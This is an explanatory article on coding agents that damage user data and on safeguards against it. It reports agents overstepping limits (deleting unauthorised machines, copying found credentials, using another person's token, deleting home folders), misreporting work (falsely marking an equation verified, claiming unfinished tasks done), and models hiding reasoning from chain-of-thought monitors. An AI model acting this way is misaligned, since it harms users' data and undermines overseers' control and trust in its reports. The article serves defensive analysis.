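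With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to make the models careful without that prompting, so they could work more independently. Sol scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, did worse, scoring 0.81 and 0.73.

An agent could get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both completes the task correctly and leaves the user's data alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.44 on this measure. So in about 39 percent of the tests, Sol did no damage but did not complete the task correctly. The tasks are difficult, but the avoidance score alone makes the models look more useful than they were.

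### Does the training carry over to a similar task?

A second test shows more clearly what the models had learned. The agent has worked for a long time in a folder where the user, or another agent, has also been making changes, and it then has to remove only its own changes. The first test never required deleting anything, but this one does, so the agent has to remember which changes it made.

| Model | User's work preserved | Agent's own changes reverted perfectly |
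|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test and worse on the second. It had apparently learned a narrow rule against reverting unexpected edits in the middle of a task. If it had learned to respect other people's work in general, it should have improved on both tests.

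OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company then trained its agents on this second task too, using simulated user work. The preservation score rose from 0.08 to 0.53, the largest increase in either table, so training against a known problem clearly helps. GPT-5.5 improved mainly at reverting its own changes, but it still got the clean-up wrong in about half the tests. OpenAI also had to recognise the second problem before it could train against it.

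Neither test covers most of the accidents described earlier, because neither measures whether an agent can tell production from staging, notice that a state file has changed or check what a token permits. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly worries that the model's good marks may not carry over to "things we did not know to look for".

Until GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained its models to follow one fixed policy for when to ask for confirmation before making purchases or sending messages. It now trains them to follow a policy written in their instructions, which OpenAI or a developer can change after release. If somebody discovers a new kind of harmful click, OpenAI can add it to the policy without retraining the model. Sol scored 0.98 on asking before financial transactions and 0.93 on confirmations in general, about the same as earlier models.

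### What OpenAI warned about before the deletions

In a June 2026 preview of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warned that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low". The full card, published on 9 July, gave three examples from OpenAI's staff.

In the first case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software, usually on a rented server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

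In the second example, the user had asked Sol to keep a job running on a remote computer, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. Without the user's authorisation, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the remote computer and restarted the job. In the third, Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false.

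OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. OpenAI grades these cases from 0 to 4. At level 3, a reasonable user would probably not have expected the action and would strongly object to it, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and OpenAI had not seen Sol take any.

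Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent when it reasons at length, and found that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse. An agent that keeps trying after an error is more useful on long tasks, but also more likely to find a credential or machine it should have left alone. Better behaviour in chat did not guarantee the same in coding, since Sol misrepresented finished work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations.

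OpenAI released Sol and advised people to supervise it, particularly in long coding sessions. The advice was sound but hard to follow, because many people use an agent for long tasks so they don't have to watch it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports similar behaviour. It describes the model as sometimes too eager in coding and computer-use tasks, taking risky actions without asking permission. In one case, the model found a GitHub token that it knew belonged to another person and used it anyway.

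### How did GPT-5.6 Sol delete people's home folders?

Within days of the full card's publication, developers reported that Sol had deleted their files. In the best-known case, Matt Shumer, an AI investor, was running Codex in its highly autonomous "Ultra" mode. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) was reviewing work during a cleanup and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, a command to delete Shumer's home folder, which holds nearly everything a person keeps on a Mac. He stopped the command, but it had already deleted most of his files.

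eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Shumer acknowledged giving Codex full access to his computer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him to offer help.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted on 16 July in Willison, 2026). OpenAI found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor the automatic reviewer. In these cases, the model tried to override the `HOME` setting to create a temporary folder, then deleted the folder that `HOME` normally refers to.

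`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. It contains the location of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings. A programmer who wants to test a program without disturbing those settings can point `HOME` at an empty temporary folder, run the test and then delete the folder. Two commands show how this can go wrong:

`HOME=/tmp/trial ./run-tests`

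`rm -rf "$HOME"`

In most Linux and Mac shells, a value set in front of a command like this applies only to that command. The tests therefore use the temporary folder, but by the second line `HOME` has its normal value again. The shell replaces `$HOME` with the location of the real home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes it without a confirmation prompt. The actual commands may have differed, but Sottiaux describes this kind of mistake.

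The first command was a sensible precaution because it kept the test away from the user's real settings. The agent's plan to delete only a folder it had created was also harmless. As with Grigorev's state file, the destructive command would have been right if one name had referred to what the agent assumed it did.

The explanation covers most, but not necessarily all, of the reports OpenAI investigated. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), Sol also deleted entire databases. Deleting a home folder would not remove a database on a remote server, so any loss of remote databases would need a different explanation.

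Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that Sottiaux called the deletions "an honest mistake" by the model and wrote that they happen "extremely rarely". The deletions may well be rare, but a handful of investigated reports isn't enough to calculate a rate unless OpenAI also says how many sessions ran with full access.

### The fixes

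OpenAI's first measures changed the product rather than the model. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that in July the company said it was rewriting the instructions Codex gives the model, steering users toward safer permission settings and adding safeguards to the harness. Sottiaux also said the deletions were undesirable even when a user had deliberately turned the protections off.

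OpenAI made more fixes in August. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, it told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training through reinforcement learning. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing the news site The Decoder, adds that a deletion command must now verify its target before it runs.

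These fixes differ in how much they cover. The instruction about system variables prevents this one mistake, if the model follows it. A check on the target of a deletion also protects against a mistyped path or a misplaced quotation mark, because it works however the agent arrived at the wrong folder. The new training could prevent a great deal if the model learned to look at what a name refers to before deleting it, but very little if it learned only to avoid one pattern of commands. GPT-5.3-Codex's results on the two tests are a reason not to assume that the model learned to look before deleting.

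### Could OpenAI have foreseen the deletions?

OpenAI had warned about this kind of harm in its system cards since November 2025, noting that simple requests could carry a hidden risk of `rm -rf`. It had also warned about Sol specifically weeks beforehand.

However, OpenAI had warned about a different failure, in which Sol might knowingly take actions the user had not authorised, such as choosing three other machines. According to Sottiaux, the model meant to delete only its own temporary folder but had the wrong location for it. A model trained to stay within its authority would still have made that mistake, because the deletion would have seemed authorised.

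Earlier reports also make the route less surprising. Zhong and colleagues had already collected the report about the file named `~`, which put a home folder at risk in a similar way. In March 2026, a user reported "another confirmed case" in the post *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). GPT-5.4, running with full access on Windows, had emptied the project folder, the desktop and several other folders. The cause may have been different, but the case shows that agents were deleting files far outside their projects before Sol existed.

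A developer can test for such a harm without predicting which mistake will cause it. After each trial on a disposable computer, a program can check whether everything outside the project folder is still there. That would catch a mistake with `HOME`, `~` or a quotation mark. The test works only if the trials include the conditions that cause the mistake, in this case full access and a task that needs a temporary folder. And if the mistake is as rare as Sottiaux says, the developer might need many thousands of trials to see it once.

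The July deletions therefore support a moderate version of the claim that training cannot anticipate every harm. Nobody had foreseen the mistake with `HOME`, and probably nobody could have listed every similar mistake. But broader testing could have revealed that the model sometimes deleted the wrong folder, and the default sandbox would have stopped the command even if nobody had foreseen the mistake.

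### Is GPT-6 Astra better?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. It credits changes throughout training, from the data used in the first stage to the way it grades the model during reinforcement learning.

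The figure of one half calls for caution because Sol may have been an easy model to improve on. Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 on a similar measure, so part of Astra's improvement may only have reversed that decline. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also describes Sol as having been "a lot worse at this than Opus and Fable", Anthropic's models.

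The number of flags may also depend on what a model writes down. To grade Sol's coding sessions, OpenAI had another model read Sol's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Sol described its planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 did, so a monitor that read only this text found them more easily. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If OpenAI graded Astra in the same way, Astra may have fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its misbehaviour.

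A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its results. A few days after publication, it added to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Even so, Astra probably causes less accidental damage than Sol on the same task, though the size of the difference is uncertain. OpenAI's separate tests in simulated browsers and workplaces, described earlier, also found far less unintended behaviour in Astra than in Sol, and it is unlikely that every test was wrong in the same direction.

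### Testing with imitation tools

Developers cannot risk real databases to find out whether an unreleased model will delete them, so many tests replace some or all of the tools with imitations. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools. A tester writes a description of a tool, such as a bank's payment service. When the agent calls the service, the emulating model writes a plausible reply. Another model then reads the whole session and judges whether the agent did anything dangerous.

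Testing with an emulator takes less work because nobody has to build the real system, such as a bank's. The emulator can also generate situations likely to expose mistakes. ToolEmu had 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, and many of its risks came from incomplete instructions rather than from an attacker. Even the safest agent at the time failed in 23.9 percent of the cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures they examined would also have been failures in the real world, and the rest were doubtful.

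OpenAI's current method takes the beginning of a real past coding session, has the new model continue from there, and compares the result with what another model does from the same point. This is harder than continuing a chat because an agent's commands change files, and the original files have usually changed since the session. OpenAI therefore has a model simulate the tools. The simulator has a copy of the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool calls with their results, read-only connectors, and a record of what happened in the original session.

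OpenAI tested how realistic the simulated sessions are by asking Sol to pick the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated. Sol wrongly picked the simulated one 42 percent of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so the imitation is good but not perfect.

The simulation predicted that Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its staff used Sol. This is good evidence that this kind of test can detect a change in a model's general tendencies before release. ToolEmu's invented scenarios could not support that kind of prediction because they were not sampled from actual work.

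But a simulated tool may hide the mistakes a test is meant to catch. Suppose an agent sets `HOME` to a temporary folder for one command and afterwards runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`. A real shell would delete the home folder. A language model simulating the shell must infer what `HOME` refers to, and it may make the same mistake as the agent. It would then report that the temporary folder was deleted, and the test would record a successful cleanup. The more similar the two models are, the more likely they are to share such an error.

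A simulator also has to make up whatever its records don't contain. It can imitate a database's reply, but it has no record that the database is the only copy. OpenAI treats its results mainly as a signal about risk within the company, because people outside use the models differently. An employee's coding session, for example, may have little in common with a session in which an agent tidies someone's personal Mac.

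*OpenAgentSafety* (2025), by Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, tests agents on a disposable computer with a working shell, file system, browser and messaging platform, instead of an imagined shell. Language models play the other people involved. After each of the more than 350 tasks, a program can inspect the computer, so the results don't depend only on a judge's reading of the conversation. In tasks that gave them an opportunity to do something unsafe, agents behaved unsafely between 51.2 percent (Claude Sonnet 3.7) and 72.7 percent (o3-mini) of the time. These rates don't measure accidents alone, because some of the simulated people had bad intentions, and both models are now old.

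An agent that ran the same commands with real tools on a disposable computer would very probably have deleted the home folder there too. But a disposable computer is tidier than a real one, and no real person makes decisions based on what the agent has changed there.

### What happened when researchers let agents loose?

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to actual use. The researchers gave agents in a live laboratory environment persistent memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, a file system and a shell. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper presents eleven cases in detail.

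In one of them, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret that had arrived by email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its own local email setup. The owner lost a working email system, and the message remained on the email provider's server. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

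The email case would have been hard to produce in a scripted test because it required a missing tool, a request from the wrong person, a copy of the message in a place the agent had not considered, and an owner who depended on the system. A test designer could now write a scenario with all four, but only because the case has already happened. The agents also kept their memories between days and dealt with several people who wanted different things, whereas most tests begin with a clean computer and one user.

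On the other hand, eleven selected cases cannot show how often anything happens. Many of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and nobody could rerun the same two weeks with a different model to see whether it did better. OpenAI's simulation can compare two models on thousands of identical starting points, and a developer needs that comparison to decide whether a new model is safer than the last. Simulations are better for measuring harms that people have already thought of, but a developer who runs only simulations will get better scores without learning about the unforeseen harms that live trials are better at finding.

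### Do more capable models cause less damage?

Among models released together in the same family, the more capable ones tend to be more careful. Sol did better than Terra and Luna on OpenAI's avoidance test, and OpenAI notes that its larger models are generally better at completing complex tasks without overwriting other people's edits. This makes sense, because keeping track of who changed what is difficult.

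The pattern is less regular between generations. GPT-5.5 was both more capable and more careful than GPT-5.2-Codex. Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but took more serious unauthorised actions, and Astra took fewer than Sol. Capability helps an agent avoid mistakes, but it also helps the agent find a way around whatever blocks it. Which effect matters more seems to depend on what the developer rewarded in training.

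Damage per task also depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose an agent with access only to a project folder causes $100 of damage in one task out of 1,000, an average of 10 cents per task. A new model makes mistakes half as often, so its owner gives it access to the customer database, where the same sort of mistake causes $1,000 of damage. The average is now 50 cents per task, five times as much. If the owner also gives the agent four times as many tasks, the total damage is twenty times as great.

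People seem to respond to better models in this way. Many Claude Code users chose to bypass permission checks, and Shumer had given Sol full access to his computer in a mode designed for high autonomy. Techzine writes that the latest models are much more intelligent but also make "more decisive mistakes". An older model that gave up at the first error would not have reached the cleanup step in which Sol deleted the home folder.

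Still, the effect of wider access has limits. Once an agent has full access to a computer, it cannot be given any more of that computer, so a more reliable model does less damage there. Owners can also adopt a better model without widening its permissions. If the permissions and the work stay the same, moving from Sol to Astra very probably reduces the expected damage. The published figures do not show whether better models reduce damage across all users, because they measure how models behave on fixed tasks, not how much more people hand over to them each year.

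## What limits the damage when an agent does something nobody foresaw?

A safeguard can stop a harmful command even if nobody predicted the mistake behind it, because the owner only has to decide in advance what to protect. If a sandbox keeps an agent's commands inside a project folder, the rest of the disk is safe whether the agent has misread `HOME`, misplaced a quotation mark or made a mistake that nobody has seen before.

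The four main ways to limit the damage are to give the agent less access, ask a person to approve its actions, have another model check them, and hold changes back until somebody has reviewed them.

### Giving the agent less access

An agent cannot delete a database that its credentials do not cover, however badly it misunderstands the task. The database server rejects the command, so the protection does not depend on the model following instructions. That is why a separate test database protected production in the reconstruction of the Replit case.

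An owner can limit the damage by giving the agent a credential that covers only staging, keeping production in a separate account, and running the agent's commands in a sandbox. Credentials can also be set to expire, so that an agent that finds an old one cannot use it. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found on disk, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway's newer connector for agents uses short-lived tokens instead. If an agent does delete data, the owner can restore it from backups kept in an account the agent cannot reach.

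Restrictions also block legitimate work, which is the main reason people loosen them. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was either too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or the use of graphics processors.

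In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex's sandbox stopped commands with hidden destructive effects, but Codex then offered to run them outside the sandbox. Protection then depended on the user's answer, and the prompt showed the command but not what it would delete. Users who see this offer often enough may turn the sandbox off altogether.

Permission rules loosen in a similar way. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active Claude Code users in the terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5 percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. A narrower rule is safer, but to write one the user has to know beforehand which commands the task needs. A broad rule saves time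 immediately and may never lead to an accident.

Access limits cannot protect whatever the agent needs for its work. An agent that updates customer records must be able to change them, so it can also fill them with wrong data. Restricting access reduces how much a mistake can destroy but does not make the mistake less likely.

### Do people read what they approve?

A person who reads a command before it runs may know something that no rule contains, such as that the branch `redesign` belongs to a colleague. Approval prompts are therefore a promising defence against unforeseen harm, if people read them.

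Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone does not show that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

Anthropic's 2026 experiment provides more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

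The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it ran the study on its own product while preparing to make automatic review the default. But even if real users caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss more than half.

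Older research found much the same with other kinds of prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app. People also tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate.

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan studied 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what they had requested. According to a summary of the results in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer of the unrequested actions than asking them to approve each action or letting a model decide. People explicitly approved most of the unrequested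 actions as they came up.

Part of the difficulty is that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). Even a simple request can produce a long command. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file, it wrapped the edit in a script with error handling and a check of the result. Its longest command in these tests was 330 characters long. A user who chooses "don't ask again" for such a command may either allow far more than they meant to or create a rule that never applies again.

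Asking for approval more often can make people less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that prompts about routine actions use up attention that a reviewer will need for a dangerous one, so a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. Anthropic's figures fit this argument. If fatigue explains the fall from 17 to 5 percent, removing the first 50 routine prompts would more than triple the chance that a user catches the dangerous one, though about four in five users would still miss it.

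People seem to look more closely at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it does not prove that they are better at spotting danger in them, because they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that products not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also suggest letting users reject a whole approach instead of just one command. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command may propose deleting it with another.

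*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may catch mistakes by watching the work as a whole, but this helps only if they are watching at the time and the damage takes longer than the nine seconds it took at PocketOS.

### Can another model do the checking?

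Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, the classifier, to check actions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Actions that only read or search files skip this check, as do edits to files inside the project. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including shell commands, calls to outside services, and commands that the user's broadest permission rules would otherwise allow. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns the decisions to the user.

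The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It leaves out the results mainly because they may contain planted instructions. The disadvantage is that the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

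In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and would have allowed only six that a tester had refused. However, these commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. In the earlier test on real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17 percent, but that test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

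Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (comparable to deleting rows from a production database) from actions the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

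This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless auto-mode sessions, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm.

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested auto mode under harder conditions, with much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests to administer software systems. These made the user's aim clear but deliberately left open which items the agent could touch or how much it could change. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer versions of three products on the same requests.

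| Test | Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

None of the checkers in the November test could reliably tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones on these tasks. The figures are not a fair ranking of the checkers, because each product judged its own agent's actions. Ji and colleagues also counted changes that never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. With those included, the share of out-of-scope actions that went through rose to 81 percent.

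In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The user doesn't specify whose files to delete, but the answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting somebody else's, and the checker approved. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

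It is debatable whether approving such an action is an error, since the checker had no access to the rule. But Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the checker should have blocked the deletion, and the agent could then have asked whose files the user meant. Applying that standard to every unstated detail would stop a lot of ordinary work.

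Stating the agent's limits helped far more than using a stronger model. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's checker with a more capable one, the stronger checker allowed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one allowed 77 in the same test. They then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions.

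The agents also behaved better. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action, whereas 91 of the 384 earlier runs without it had ended with an out-of-scope change. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they mentioned every rule that mattered, including rules for dangers a user might not think of.

A checker may also approve an action that it has rated as lacking authorisation. Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

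Automatic checks take some time and computing power, and they sometimes interrupt harmless work. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### Looking at what a command did

People and classifiers that approve commands usually judge them by their text, which may not reveal their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A project file called the Makefile determines what gets deleted. In one project the command removes only the build files, while in another the same command also removes the source code and the project's history.

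YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent and the disk and lets the agent's commands run without yet changing the real files. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in its own records and leaves the original on the disk. When a command edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the edit to the copy. The agent's next command runs as if the real files had changed.

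Suppose an agent runs a script to remove temporary files, but the script also deletes the project's README. After the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of what changed. If the agent notices that the README is gone, it can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them if returning was a mistake. At the end of the session, the user sees the overall changes and either commits them to disk or discards them, because the agent cannot commit its own changes.

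Undoing a change does not help if an agent has read a password and passed it on. YoloFS therefore lets users set rules for individual files and folders, such as read-only or "ask first". If a command tries to open an "ask first" file, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user. If nobody answers in time, it refuses access. The rule applies whichever program tries to open the file, so it does not depend on recognising dangerous commands.

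Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The tools ranged from readable scripts to compiled programs without available source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, where it examined the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a code style checker deleted two files, which the agent considered unusual for such a tool.

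In one of the other three tasks, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent assumed this was normal deployment behaviour. But the original was still on the disk, and the user could discard the deletion.

YoloFS did not hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with it and 0.9 times without. Reading and writing files was about as fast as usual, and committing more than 100,000 changed files after a large programming job took 3.5 seconds. But the 11 damaging tasks used projects of only 10 to 41 lines, where an unexpected deletion is easy to see. In a real project, the deletion could be one of hundreds of changes and harder to notice.

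Wu and colleagues extended the test to 102 tasks with hidden damage and compared YoloFS with their own system, Caper. Caper also runs each command before making its effects permanent, but it shows the effects to a separate model, which decides whether to keep them. With no safeguard, damage remained in 71.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.7 percent with Claude Code's auto mode, 35.3 percent with YoloFS and 7.8 percent with Caper.

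The YoloFS figure covers damage that the agent left in place, which a user might still have discarded in the final review. The agent never returned to an earlier snapshot in 36 of its 102 runs, and 33 of those ended with damage. A separate reviewer therefore seems to help, perhaps because it is not trying to finish the task. Wu and colleagues designed Caper and ran each task only once per system. They also used other companies' models for both the agent and the auto mode classifier, so auto mode may perform differently in Anthropic's own setup.

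Caper's reviewer also raised fewer false alarms when it could see a command's effects. For each damaging task, Wu and colleagues made a harmless version with the same request and command. The reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions when it could not see the effects and 1 percent when it could. Running commands this way added about half a second to each approved command.

The final review in YoloFS still relies on human approval, and a tired user may accept the changes without reading them. But the user makes one decision about changes that have already happened, instead of hundreds about commands whose effects they have to guess.

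### Holding back changes to databases and cloud services

A file system on the user's computer cannot delay a deletion on someone else's server. The company that runs the server has to do that, as Railway now does by delaying customers' volume deletions for 48 hours.

A delay before deletion protects data only on the routes it covers. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the deletion at PocketOS. An employee replied that the 48-hour window did not cover this deletion, which had gone through the API. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out valid instructions immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on this. Agents also use the API, so the delay was missing on the route where they were most likely to need it.

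Delayed deletion works without anyone having to judge whether a deletion was a mistake, so it also covers mistakes nobody foresaw. It uses some of the provider's storage, and customers who want sensitive data gone must wait. It does not help if nobody notices within two days, or if the agent overwrites the data instead of deleting it.

Some providers also hold changes before applying them. Railway's own agent only proposes destructive changes, and the user must approve them before they take effect. This saved danniel-porto's volume.

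Another option is to rehearse a change on an imitation of the cloud service. Mishra (2026), in *Give Your AI Agent an Undo Button for AWS State*, demonstrates this with LocalStack, his company's program for imitating AWS on a developer's machine. The agent deployed a one-line change that looked harmless but destroyed the data stored in the imitation. It noticed the loss and restored a saved copy, and no real data was at risk. One vendor demonstration does not show how often rehearsal catches such mistakes, and an imitation can reveal only the behaviour its makers have reproduced.

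*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that combines these ideas by treating an agent's whole task as a transaction. The system can undo changes to local files and data, and it queues outside effects, such as messages. It makes the local changes permanent and sends the messages only if the task passes its checks.

A queue works well for a newsletter but badly when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. An agent cannot choose a hotel near a customer's office while its question to the customer is still in the queue. Somebody must then release the question early or let the task stop.

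### One deletion, four safeguards

The deletion of Shumer's home folder shows how differently the four measures work. Suppose the mistake with `HOME` caused the deletion, and he had used only one of the measures at a time.

| Measure | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Would it have made the loss repairable? |
|---|---|---|
| Less access | Mostly. Codex's default sandbox would have limited the deletion to the project folder | Yes, if he had a recent backup that the agent could not reach |
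| Human approval | Only if he had read the command and realised which folder it would delete | No |
| Automatic check | Probably, unless the checker made the same mistake about `HOME` | No |
| Staging | No, but the command would have left the files on the disk untouched | Yes, until he committed the changes |

The sandbox and staging would have worked even if nobody had recognised the danger before the command ran. Human approval and the automatic check both depend on recognising it, so they may miss the same commands. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, only six more than the classifier alone. Adding a sandbox or a backup to a classifier would probably help more than adding a second reviewer, because either one protects data even when every reviewer is wrong.

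YoloFS could not have undone the deletion at PocketOS, because the data was on Railway's servers. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion. An automatic check might have too, since Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block agents from searching for usable credentials. If Railway's 48-hour delay had already covered the API, the loss would have been repairable within minutes.

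None of the four measures can undo an effect that has already reached another person or company. Compensating actions can offset some of these effects, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have acted on what another is trying to reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeating an action after a lost connection is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through, or if the service recognises duplicates.

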